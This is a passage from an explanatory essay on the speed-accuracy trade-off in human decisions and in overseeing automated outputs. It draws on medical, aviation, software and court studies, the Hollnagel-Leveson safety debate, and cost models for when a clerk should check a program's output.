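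Whether people find the best threshold is less clear. Heitz writes that they "closely match" it, even when it changes between blocks of trials, but he notes that some people do not adjust to the pace of the task and that those who do may need 20 trials. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) also reports near-optimal reward rates for people who combined information from more than one sense.

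Other experiments found that people were too cautious. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested four predictions of the theory in two experiments. On average, participants responded more slowly and accurately than was best for their earnings. All four predictions held for the 30–50% who earned the highest rewards, but selecting people by their earnings weakens this support because it favours those whose thresholds happened to be near the best one.

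Practice removes much of the excess caution. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, trained 17 adults in 13 to 15 daily sessions and paid them two cents for each correct answer. At first the participants clearly favoured accuracy over earnings. By the end they were close to the best trade-off when the dots were fairly clear. They used one threshold for all levels of difficulty, but earned almost as much as they would have with a separate one for each. Balci and colleagues attribute the remaining caution to people's uncertainty about time intervals, which makes it sensible to err towards a higher threshold.

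The largest recent test supports the same conclusion. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, analysed 341 students in three experiments. Some had a minute for each block of trials, and others had 40 trials to complete at their own pace. Some were told to earn as many points per minute as they could. Every group was too cautious but moved closer to the best threshold over the 20 blocks. Taylor and colleagues excluded students who were right less than 60% of the time. Some of those students may have been hasty, so the results could exaggerate how cautious people are in general.

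In the third experiment, Taylor and colleagues removed the extra delay after errors, which lowered the best threshold, and the gap between the students' threshold and the best one grew. They suspect that some earlier reports of near-optimal behaviour came from tasks in which the best threshold happened to be close to people's usual level of caution. I think the most plausible reading of the mixed results is that people respond to incentives, but start from a habit of caution and change it slowly.

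The students learned after every answer whether it was right, whereas the clerk may never hear about a silent error. This difference may explain why these findings seem to conflict with Rasmussen's model, in which workers drift towards too little care.

### Where the model stops applying

The simple model assumes that all questions are equally difficult, which is rarely true of a pile of claims or of job applications, an example used in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (2017). When difficulty varies, a long deliberation is a sign of a hard case, and it can be better to lower the threshold as time passes. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, reach a similar result for choices between things a person values. They also show that diffusion models stop being optimal when some assumptions about the task change.

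Misleading evidence is a more serious problem for an overseer. In an extended version of the model, the drift varies from case to case and sometimes points towards the wrong answer. If the average drift is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, this happens in about 2.3% of cases, and raising the threshold cannot bring the error rate below that figure. A clerk who spends longer studying a claims program's mistaken summary will only become more confident in the mistake, so she needs to look at other evidence.

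The model cannot represent that step, because the person in it cannot choose what to look at. The dots arrive at a pace she doesn't control, and she decides only when to stop watching. The clerk chooses which document to open first, and a good choice may settle in ten seconds what an hour with the photographs would not. Part of the clerk's skill is knowing where a claim of this kind usually goes wrong, so two equally cautious clerks can spend the same time on a file and differ greatly in accuracy.

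A clerk can also revise her decisions, whereas in the model a decision is final once it reaches a threshold. She can approve the undisputed part of a claim today, request a missing receipt and decide the rest next week. If a mistake is easy to reverse, a quick first decision may be better even if it is often wrong. A decision to pay is harder to reverse than a decision not to pay, so she has reason to set different thresholds for the two.

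Finally, she can ask someone else. A colleague who used to inspect storm damage may recognise from one photograph something the clerk could not have worked out alone. The question takes the clerk one minute and her colleague five, and if he is out until Thursday, the customer waits three days. The model does not distinguish between these times, so it cannot show whether asking him made the work slower.

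## Does thoroughness always cost efficiency in real work?

A participant in a dot experiment has to work with the evidence on the screen. People at work can get better tools, reorganise a task or prepare in the morning for a busy afternoon, so the laboratory results do not settle whether care always costs them time. "Always" could mean any of three things:

- A person with given skills and tools who hurries a task will, on average, do it less well.
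- An organisation that wants better work over a year has to accept less output or higher costs.
- No change of tool, method or design can make work both faster and better.

Hollnagel's principle is that people normally trade efficiency against thoroughness and cannot maximise both at once. It depends mostly on how people work when they are in a hurry, and it can hold even if some changes improve both. For example, a better screen may help an insurance clerk work faster and more thoroughly, but the clerk still has to decide how long to spend on each file.

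### Doctors who look for longer

The most direct test is to make people hurry. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They had 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

Five radiologists is a small sample, and *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* (Radiology Business) reports a warning from Muroff and Berlin that many articles on the subject rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (AuntMinnieEurope) describes a contrary result, in which radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans with a reporting error and 25.0 minutes on those without.

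That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the radiologists chose their own pace and probably spent longer on difficult scans, which would hide any harm from hurrying. The sample was also small, at 27 CT scans, and reporting times varied widely.

A larger study covers CT colonography, in which a radiologist searches a scan of the large bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) analysed 5,191 scans that seven radiologists had read at two hospitals. Radiologists who read more slowly than their colleagues found more polyps, but the link was weak, with 16% more reading time associated with a 1% higher detection rate. Seven radiologists are also too few to rule out that the slower ones were simply more skilled.

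The number of scans a radiologist had already read that day made a bigger difference. Doctors later confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scan came first, but in only 7.6% of those whose scan came fifth or later. At one hospital the radiologists also sped up, from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 by the fifth. At the other, their detection rate fell even though they kept the same pace, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Obaro and colleagues suspect fatigue and recommend at least 20 minutes a scan and no more than four scans without a break. A tired reader can be both slow and inaccurate, and better work after a half-hour break may make up for some of the lost time.

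The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy. The doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling it back out, looking for adenomas, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous. Barclay and colleagues timed 12 experienced gastroenterologists in one large practice (*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, 2006). According to NEJM Journal Watch, those who took more than six minutes on average to withdraw the camera found adenomas in 28.3% of screened patients, compared with 11.8% for their faster colleagues. The average times came from examinations in which the doctor removed no polyps, so time spent removing them does not explain the difference.

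A randomised trial largely rules out the possibility that slower doctors miss less only because they are more skilled or more conscientious. Four highly skilled doctors, using the same equipment throughout, took either three or six minutes for the withdrawal in 200 randomly assigned patients. Each patient's doctor then examined the bowel again for six minutes to see what the first pass had missed. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the miss rate was 48% after three minutes and 23% after six.

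The benefit continues past six minutes. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 31,780 examinations, each additional minute of withdrawal was associated with 14% higher odds of finding an adenoma, after adjustment for the patient's age, sex and bowel preparation. This may be partly because doctors took longer when they had found something. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* reports that professional societies recommend a minimum of six minutes and describes further gains up to about nine.

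Doctors do not always take the six minutes. When researchers at a Swiss university hospital secretly timed seven experienced gastroenterologists, the median withdrawal took 4.5 minutes. But NEJM Journal Watch notes that withdrawal time has had limited impact when hospitals used it as their only measure of quality, presumably because doctors need better technique as well as more time. *Negative effect of prolonged cecal intubation time on adenoma detection* treats the doctor's skill and effort as equally critical. A doctor can take six minutes to withdraw the camera and still not look behind the folds of the bowel.

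### Nurses with twenty seconds

One experiment seems to contradict the claim about a person in a hurry. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2014), in *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations*, asked 97 student and experienced nurses to judge whether 25 simulated patients, based on real hospital records, were at risk of sudden deterioration. The nurses judged each patient from five signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate. They had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 patients and no time limit for the other 13.

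With easy patients, the nurses were right 89.7% of the time under the time limit and 88.1% without it. With difficult patients, they were right 39.2% of the time under the limit and 40.9% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the nurses relied less on heart rate when timed. It carried about 30% of the weight in their untimed judgements and 10% in their timed ones. Breathing rate remained the most important sign in both.

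The nurses therefore became less thorough, in that they considered less information, without becoming less accurate. Yang and colleagues point out that heart rate may not predict deterioration very well, so the nurses may have dropped a sign they hardly needed. Experienced people often know what they can leave out, and spending longer on a judgement only helps if it produces more useful evidence.

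However, the experiment is a weak test of time pressure in difficult cases. The numbers of judgements imply that only one of the eight difficult patients was in the timed set, so the 39.2% comes from 97 nurses judging a single patient. The 20-second limit was also mild. A ward manager had suggested it as realistic, and a group of specialist nurses had approved it. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which nurses' judgements became significantly worse under time pressure.

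Together with the colonoscopy trial, this suggests that the trade-off for one person is real but larger in some tasks than in others. A doctor who cuts an inspection from six minutes to three loses a lot because part of the bowel is still unseen, but if the most useful sign is already on the monitor, a nurse may lose nothing by cutting a minute to 20 seconds.

### Working to rule

A busy service can depend heavily on shortcuts. In July 1968, the new American air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, told its members to work to rule by keeping aircraft exactly as far apart as the rules required. Delays spread from New York, as the historian Joseph McCartin recounts in *Collision Course* (2011).

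Small margins can quickly add up to long delays in such work. Suppose aircraft approach a runway at 150 knots (nautical miles an hour). If controllers leave 2.5 nautical miles between them, one lands every 60 seconds, or 60 an hour. If they leave 3 miles, one lands every 72 seconds, or 50 an hour. An airport that schedules 60 arrivals an hour would then have ten aircraft waiting after one hour and twenty after two.

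Working to rule is an imperfect test of thoroughness, because people who want to cause delay can choose the slowest way of obeying each rule. Following a rule also isn't the same as being thorough. A wider gap between aircraft gives a controller more time to correct a mistake, but filling in a form that nobody reads makes nothing safer. The delays of 1968 are good evidence that the timetable depended on controllers bending the rules, but they don't show how much safer passengers were once controllers followed them.

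### Surgical checklists

A check can also save more time than it takes. Operating teams using the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and whether all the instruments are accounted for.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 7,700 operations in eight hospitals around the world, before and after teams began using a checklist. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Complications lengthen hospital stays and lead to more operations, so a fall of that size would save far more staff time than pausing for the checklist takes. But the study had no control group, and the hospitals may have been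 improving for other reasons.

Surgical checklists brought little of the benefit seen elsewhere when the Canadian province of Ontario introduced them. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) analysed more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, changes small enough to be due to chance.

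Suppose the pauses take two minutes per operation, or about 33 hours per 1,000 operations. Teams would spend 50 minutes pausing for each complication prevented if the checklist prevents 40 per 1,000 operations, as in the eight hospitals, but 83 hours if it prevents 0.4, as the Ontario results suggest when taken at face value. The same check could save or waste a hospital's time, depending on how many errors there are to catch and how well the team uses the list.

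Haugen and colleagues (2015) again found a large benefit in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals one surgical specialty at a time, in random order, so a general trend is a less likely explanation. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and patients went home 0.8 days earlier on average. One possible reason for Ontario's result is that its hospitals reported their own compliance with a government policy. A hospital can report that a team used the checklist even if a nurse ticked every box while the surgeon was washing his hands.

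### Factories and software teams

Manufacturing researchers have argued for decades about whether a factory must choose between quality and cost. Wickham Skinner of Harvard Business School held that it must decide what to be good at. Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, proposed that the best factories build up their strengths in order, first quality, then dependable delivery, speed and finally low cost. They compared this to building a cone of sand, which can only grow taller if its base grows wider. Quality comes first because it makes everything later cheaper, since workers who produce fewer faulty parts spend less time on repairs, replacements and complaints.

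Their survey of 187 European manufacturers can show that some factories do well on several measures at once, but not that the order of improvement was the reason. Schmenner and Swink (1998), in *On Theory in Operations Management*, reconciled the two views with the idea of a performance frontier. A factory with a lot of waste can improve quality and cost together, but one that is already close to the best its equipment allows can improve one only by worsening the other.

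Software teams provide similar evidence. DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed them for more than ten years. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes and how long a change takes to reach users, and stability by how many releases cause a failure and how quickly the team recovers. In most of these surveys, teams that released quickly also had fewer failures. A likely reason is that fast teams release small changes, which are easier to test and undo, and a fault is easier to find in a small change than among the thousands in a twice-yearly release.

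The pattern has exceptions. In DORA's 2024 report, the group that ranked second overall released changes more often than the group below it, but 20% of its changes caused a failure, compared with 10% in the slower group. The same report estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% fall in stability. In the 2025 report, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

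The 2025 result looks more like an ordinary trade-off. If AI helps developers write code faster than their colleagues can review and test it, more faults will reach users unless the team also speeds up its testing. But DORA relies on what respondents report about their own teams, and its surveys cannot rule out that pressure to deliver leads teams both to adopt AI sooner and to release less stable software.

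### Mammograms with fewer readings

Swedish breast screening provides stronger evidence that a new tool can improve both speed and quality. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

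Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that radiologists using the AI system did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The share of women called back who turned out not to have cancer was almost the same, 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. By 2026 they had found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, which is good evidence that doing fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

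The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the saving in time may be somewhat different. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no change can improve both speed and quality. It is still consistent with the claim that a person who hurries misses more. Radiologists in the AI group still had to decide how long to look at each image, and nothing in the trial suggests that they could have halved that time without missing more.

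### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court issues a default judgment for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued by debt collectors respond, so a court attorney is often the only person who checks the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each case. In that time they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

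This speed leads to errors. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused judgment in 4%, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections in 32%. The trained law students who did the audit averaged 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, the court would need about 7,000 hours a year, instead of 2,000, to review as many as 30,000 requests.

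The team then built an assistant that uses a large language model to recommend whether a case meets each requirement and to quote the relevant passages from the file, with links to the pages. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also spent 12.8 fewer seconds on it, a reduction of 25.9%.

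The improvement was largest where a student had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. Finding a date in 55 pages takes a while, but comparing a quoted date with the page it came from takes seconds. The assistant reduced the work of checking, so students could check just as well in less time.

The table shows the five requirements that some cases failed. The catch rate here is the share of faulty cases that students rejected.

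| Requirement | Faulty cases (of 204) | Accuracy without / with assistant | Catch rate without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, within the time limit for suing | 32 | 78% / 88% | 91% / 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% / 92% | 68% / 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% / 91% | 61% / 94% |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 86% / 95% | 79% / 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% / 93% | 50% / 50% |

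Most of the gain in accuracy came from students rejecting fewer sound cases. The share of faulty cases they caught rose for three requirements, stayed the same for one and fell for one, the debtor's address. These figures are based on very few faulty cases, and the fall reflects a single case. Some students also accepted the assistant's wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right, although they caught most of its mistakes.

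The time saving may not carry over to the court. The students had up to ten minutes per case and averaged roughly 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 with it. The court's attorneys already take only four minutes, so the main benefit for them could be fewer errors at about the same speed. The attorneys are also more experienced than the students, and their habits may change as they get used to the assistant, which the students used for only a single session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

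A court with such a tool could either have its attorneys finish sooner or have them use the time saved to enforce rules it now applies loosely. Several of its judges are already considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, although this would mean more manual work.

### Could any result count against the principle?

The joint gains expose a weakness in Hollnagel's principle, which can be made to fit any outcome and so can't predict which one will occur. If a clerk speeds up and makes more errors, she has traded thoroughness for efficiency. If she makes fewer, a defender of the principle can reply that somebody was thorough earlier, perhaps the person who designed her screen. If her errors stay the same, the defender can look for something else she gave up.

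One reply is that the principle is a guide to asking questions, not a prediction. An investigator who expects a trade-off will ask what else people had to do that day, and may learn something useful even if the answer is "nothing much". This is a fair defence of the principle's usefulness, but it gives up the claim that people "practically always" make the trade-off, which is a claim about frequency.

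A better reply is for the defender to make the claim specific before looking at the results, by naming the people, their tools, the period and the measure of success. "These four doctors will miss more adenomas in three minutes than in six" could have been false, but it turned out to be true. "These nurses will judge patients less accurately in 20 seconds" turned out to be false, at least for the easy patients. The defender cannot then rescue the principle by pointing out that the nurses ignored heart rate, unless he had said beforehand that ignoring it would count as a loss.

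Stated this way, the principle is more accurate for a person in a hurry who still has useful evidence to collect than for an organisation over a year. A hospital that introduces a checklist may spend more time, less time or about the same, and one cannot predict which from the principle without knowing how much waste and error the hospital started with.

### Leveson's case for designing the conflict out

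The safety engineer Nancy Leveson rejects the idea that safety has to compete with productivity. In her 2020 paper, she quotes Hollnagel's conclusion that the two compete under Safety-I, the approach that concentrates on preventing failures, and asks what evidence he has. She argues that preventing accidents usually raises productivity because accidents are so disruptive, and that operators who do not have to worry about causing a tragedy can give more attention to working efficiently.

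Safety plausibly pays for itself in a chemical plant, where one explosion can stop production for months. This is less clear in an insurance office, where the employer may lose very little when a clerk wrongly refuses a claim and the customer does not complain. Whether safety pays for itself depends on who bears the cost of an accident or error and how soon.

A 2026 paper on health care develops her alternative. Leveson wants engineers to consider safety from the first concept of a system, so that conflicts between productivity and safety are "eliminated or minimized". One of her examples is the tubing that carries medication, oxygen and nutrition to patients. If every tube has the same connector, a nurse can attach one to the wrong line, so she has to check each connection. If the connectors have different shapes, the wrong ones do not fit, which saves the nurse the time spent checking and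 makes the patient safer.

But she also notes that universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, so the hospital gives up those benefits, even though the nurse does not see the loss. Sometimes the remaining accidents may cost more than the special connectors, and the safer design then saves money in the long run. When they don't, Leveson accepts that designers have to settle for reducing the danger. She writes elsewhere in the paper that there are "always tradeoffs" in deciding how much protection to build in.

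Her account of outpatient surgery closely resembles Hollnagel's work. Hospitals moved more complex operations to outpatient units to save money, then added safeguards such as minimum staffing, pauses before procedures and extra checklists. The safeguards slowed the work, so doctors and nurses often waived them. She also uses Rasmussen's argument that people drift towards the limits of safe behaviour as they look for efficiency.

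The best reply from Hollnagel's side is that good design also means being thorough now to be efficient later. Engineers spend months analysing how tubes get misconnected so that nurses can save seconds at every bedside. The engineers still face the trade-off, but they make it once, with time to think, instead of leaving it to a nurse at four in the morning. Designers also cannot prepare for everything. Leveson agrees that people must remain in these systems to handle unforeseen events, and those people will still be short of time.

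Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about less than their tone suggests. Both accept that workers face conflicts between speed and safety, and that managers should not simply tell them to be more careful. Leveson thinks engineers can remove many of these conflicts before work begins, while Hollnagel emphasises those that remain. The connector example supports Leveson, because a nurse who cannot make the mistake needs no skill at judging when to check. In the outpatient example, safeguards existed but people under pressure worked around them, which supports Hollnagel.

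### Cooper's challenge to the evidence

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Dominic Cooper (2020) criticises the evidence for Safety-II, the approach Hollnagel built around learning from work that goes right, and for several related movements. He found no peer-reviewed study showing that any of them reduces injuries. One review he cites covered 472 publications on resilience engineering, the field from which Safety-II grew, without reporting any demonstrated effect on safety performance.

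He also doubts that organisations should leave safety decisions to the people doing the work. His example is deep-sea fishing, where skippers who decide alone keep fishing in ever more dangerous conditions. He contrasts this with research in which formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal incidents. The findings come from separate studies, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, the skippers illustrate both the trade-off Hollnagel describes and why describing it is not enough. Each extra haul brings money that day, and nobody on board can tell the skipper to stop.

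Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) give a partial answer in *Safety II professionals*. In their version of Safety-II, safety staff help front-line workers judge when to trade one goal against another and make sure they have the resources to change course, rather than simply leaving them to decide. For a fishing company, that might mean agreeing before the voyage on the wave height at which the boat turns back, and paying the crew for the lost catch. Provan and colleagues add that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals, most of whom work in the conventional way, improve their organisations' safety results.

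That answer brings the two sides closer, but the trials are still missing. Cooper can cite decades of research on particular conventional methods, while Safety-II had nothing comparable in 2020. But he is criticising a programme for managing safety, and a manager could reject that programme entirely and still expect a doctor to miss more adenomas in three minutes than in six.

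## When is it worth checking an automated output?

Before an insurance clerk decides how long to spend on a claim file, she has to decide whether to open it at all. Opening it takes time whether or not the program has made a mistake, and usually it hasn't. Whether she spends that time well depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output is wrong, which is one minus the program's reliability
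- *d*, the chance that a check finds the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss if an error passes
- *c*, the checking cost

If she approves the output unchecked, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she checks it, she pays *c* for certain and an error still passes with probability *p* × (1 − *d*), so the expected total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

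The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

### How a better program can let more errors through

Suppose a check costs €2 of the clerk's time and finds 70% of errors, and a wrong decision costs €200 in complaints, appeals and lost customers. A check then pays for itself if *p* is above 2 / (0.7 × 200), or about 1.43%. The table shows the results if she checks only the claims above that error rate.

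| Error rate *p* | Does she check? | Errors that pass, per 10,000 claims | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 150 | €5.00 |
| 3% | Yes | 90 | €3.80 |
| 1.5% | Yes | 45 | €2.90 |
| 1.4% | No | 140 | €2.80 |
| 1% | No | 100 | €2.00 |
| 0.4% | No | 40 | €0.80 |

When an update lowers the program's error rate from 1.5% to 1.4%, the share of claims that reach customers with an error roughly triples, from 0.45% to 1.4%, even though the expected cost falls. Customers would see fewer errors than before only if the program's error rate dropped below 0.45%.

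The clerk's arithmetic is correct. If she kept checking at an error rate of 1.4%, only 42 errors per 10,000 claims would pass, but the cost would be €2.84 per claim instead of €2.80. The two choices cost almost the same, so a small misjudgement can change which one is cheaper. If a wrong decision really costs €205, for example, checking everything is cheaper. A manager who looks only at total cost will see hardly any difference between the two policies, even though checking stops 98 more errors per 10,000 claims.

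Stopping checks at the threshold causes a larger jump in missed errors when the checks are better. It multiplies the errors that pass by 1 / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of errors that checks find. The multiplier is 3.3 if checks find 70% of errors and 10 if they find 90%. The example also keeps *d* fixed, although people tend to find a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

### Wrong changes and other people's losses

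Checking can also do harm. The careful clerk in the first example of oversight caught 40 of 50 wrong proposals but wrongly changed 40 correct ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, her checks had no net benefit, even ignoring her time. A check by a clerk like her is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents exceeds the value of her time plus the expected loss from wrong changes.

The overseer may also bear only part of *L*. If a wrong refusal costs the insurer and the customer €200 between them but costs the clerk the equivalent of €20, perhaps in an awkward conversation with her manager, her own threshold is 2 / (0.7 × 20), or 14.3%. At any error rate between 1.43% and 14.3%, other people would be better off if she checked, but she has a reason not to. This assumes that she bears the whole cost of checking, which is roughly true if she has a daily target to meet. Employers and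 laws can change both her share of the loss and her cost of checking.

### Unchecked outputs teach nothing

The clerk has to estimate *p*, largely from the errors she has found, and she finds silent errors only by checking. If she thinks the program is worse than it is, she checks, finds few errors and tends to correct her estimate. If she thinks it is better than it is, she stops checking and sees nothing that could change her mind, so her mistake can last.

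Suppose the insurer changes its policy terms, nobody updates the program, and the error rate rises from 1.4% to 5%. Without checks, the expected cost per claim rises from €2.80 to €10. Checking every claim would limit it to €5. The proposals look the same as before. Customers may eventually complain if the program wrongly refuses their claims, but probably not if they receive too much.

She can guard against this by opening a few files at random, even when no single check pays for itself. Checking five a day costs €10. At an error rate of 5%, she would find an error in 3.5% of her checks and have a 95% chance of finding at least one within 85 checks, or 17 working days. But one error would be weak evidence of a change, because at the old rate she would have had a 57% chance of finding at least one. After 300 checks the difference would be fairly clear, at about ten errors instead of three,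 but at five a day that takes 60 working days. She could do 300 checks in three days by checking every claim, but she would discover the problem only if she happened to do them after the change.

### How often to look

Engineers met a similar problem in control rooms and cockpits, where one person watches many instruments. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, began with the fact that the eyes can rest on only one place at a time. An operator therefore has to sample each source of information in turn, and must somehow determine how often to do so.

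In Senders's experiments, people watched four or six dials and pressed a switch whenever a pointer passed a limit. The pointers moved unpredictably, some slowly and some fast. His simplest model, periodic sampling, uses the theorem from communication engineering that one has to sample a signal at least twice as often as its highest frequency to reconstruct it. An observer therefore has to look every 10 seconds at a pointer whose quickest swing back and forth takes 20 seconds, and every 2.5 seconds at one whose quickest swing takes 5.

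Senders also proposed a random constrained model, in which people look at the dials in random order but give each its proper share of looks. In his conditional model, the next look depends on the last reading, so people look again sooner at a pointer that was close to its limit. *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) reviews all three models. Senders's main finding, that people look at a dial more often in proportion to how fast its signal can change, held up in a replication with modern eye-tracking equipment.

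People might look at a fast dial because they expect it to have moved or because movement catches the eye. *Expectancy or Salience?* repeated the dial experiments with a display window that followed the participant's gaze to separate these explanations. The difference matters outside the laboratory because nothing moves in a closed claim file, so the clerk can rely only on her expectations to decide when to look.

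Senders's periodic model assigns no penalty to taking a reading or missing one. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, added penalties in a 1970 paper on how often a supervisor should sample. A reading becomes less valuable as it ages, because the process may have changed, but each new reading carries a penalty. The best interval balances the lost value against that penalty.

A simple version for the claims desk works as follows. The clerk can run a set of old claims with known answers through the program, which costs €100 and reliably shows whether something has gone wrong. On average, the program develops a fault once in 200 working days, and an undetected fault costs €1,000 a day. If she runs the test every *T* days, a fault lasts *T*/2 days on average before she finds it, so

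cost per day = 100/*T* + (1/200) × 1,000 × *T*/2.

The cost is lowest, at €32 a day, when *T* is about 6.3 days. Testing daily would cost about €102 a day, and testing every 20 days would cost about €55 a day. If faults became four times as frequent, she should test twice as often, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the fault rate.

The checking rule treats each output as a separate decision. Sheridan's approach also gives the operator a reason to check a program that has been doing well, because the last check becomes less informative each day. But the approach still requires a fault rate, which nobody knows for a new program. Researchers disagree about whether operators who rarely check a reliable system are checking too little or following the best schedule.

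### Choosing which outputs to check

An average error rate can hide the fact that some outputs are more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims involve unusual policies, and that the program is wrong on 9.5% of these and 0.5% of the rest. The average error rate is 1.4%, just below the threshold, so a clerk who knew only the average would check nothing. The next table compares her options, with the same costs as before.

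| What she checks | Files opened | Errors that pass | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14 | €2,800 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 4.2 | €2,840 |
| The 100 unusual claims | 100 | 7.4 | €1,670 |

Checking only the unusual claims costs much less than either of the other policies and prevents about half of the errors with a tenth of the work. The benefit depends entirely on recognising risky claims before opening them. If she picked 100 claims at random, the total would be €2,804, and 13 of the 14 errors would still pass. She should also check some ordinary claims occasionally, or she would never learn if they became risky too.

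The loss from an error can vary, as can the error rate. A €50,000 claim may deserve a check that an €80 claim does not. The time and effort needed to check and correct an output also vary. In pilot studies for *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people reviewed an AI's attempts to mark faces in video and spent most of their time and effort on a small fraction of the recommendations. False detections took the longest to correct and might need adjusting frame by frame.

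*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports times for a similar task, labelling medical terms in notes. People took a median of 5 seconds to confirm a correct suggestion, compared with 7 seconds to choose a label unaided. When the suggestion was wrong, they took on average 5 seconds longer than people who worked from scratch. Very roughly, such suggestions would stop saving time if more than two in seven were wrong.

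The suggestions also led people to miss more of the less obvious compound terms, which those times do not reflect. People marked a median of 64% of these terms without suggestions, but only 31% with them. Carefully checking each suggestion would not have revealed a term that the software never suggested, so *d* can be high for errors in an output and close to zero for omissions from it.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people classified shapes with automated help. When the task was difficult, they were more likely to seek help, and it influenced them more. People may therefore rely most on automation when checking it takes the most effort. If automation also makes the most mistakes on difficult cases, the checking rule could still justify checking them despite the effort.

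### When checking is complicated

Under the rule, people should check less when checking takes more effort. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) looked for this pattern in earlier research. Verification complexity is the amount of information a person has to process to establish whether an output is right. Reading one number off a gauge is simple, while confirming a diagnosis may require a patient's history, several test results and knowledge of how they fit together.

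Lyell and Coiera selected 40 of 890 papers, all describing tasks in which people could have verified the automation and done the work by hand. Human factors researchers had mostly thought that automation bias occurred only when people did several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and verification was complex. The evidence is fairly weak, because the studies measured automation bias in different ways and few reported whether it was statistically significant compared with a control group.

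*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested whether task complexity affects automation bias errors. Some scenarios had three medicines to prescribe and others had eight, with more facts about the patient to compare them against. Contrary to what the researchers expected, the extra complexity had no effect on these errors.

A later analysis of the same experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), reports how much time the 120 medical students spent checking. They could open a drug reference for each medicine, and the researchers told them to trust it over the alerts. Among scenarios in which students opened at least one reference, they spent 34% of their time on references when there were no alerts and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. The share was 33.6% in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Complex scenarios took about twice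 as long, so students seem to have spent around a minute on references in both, even though the complex scenarios had eight medicines to look up and the simple ones had three.

It was partly sensible for the students to check less. If alerts catch most of the dangerous prescriptions, fewer errors remain for the student to find, so checking is less useful. But the students did not know how reliable the alerts were, and when the alerts were wrong, fewer students opened the reference they needed than when there were no alerts.

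Even among students who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still acted on the alert. That would put *d* at about 0.54 for this kind of error. A check that weak would raise the clerk's threshold from 1.43% to 1.85%.

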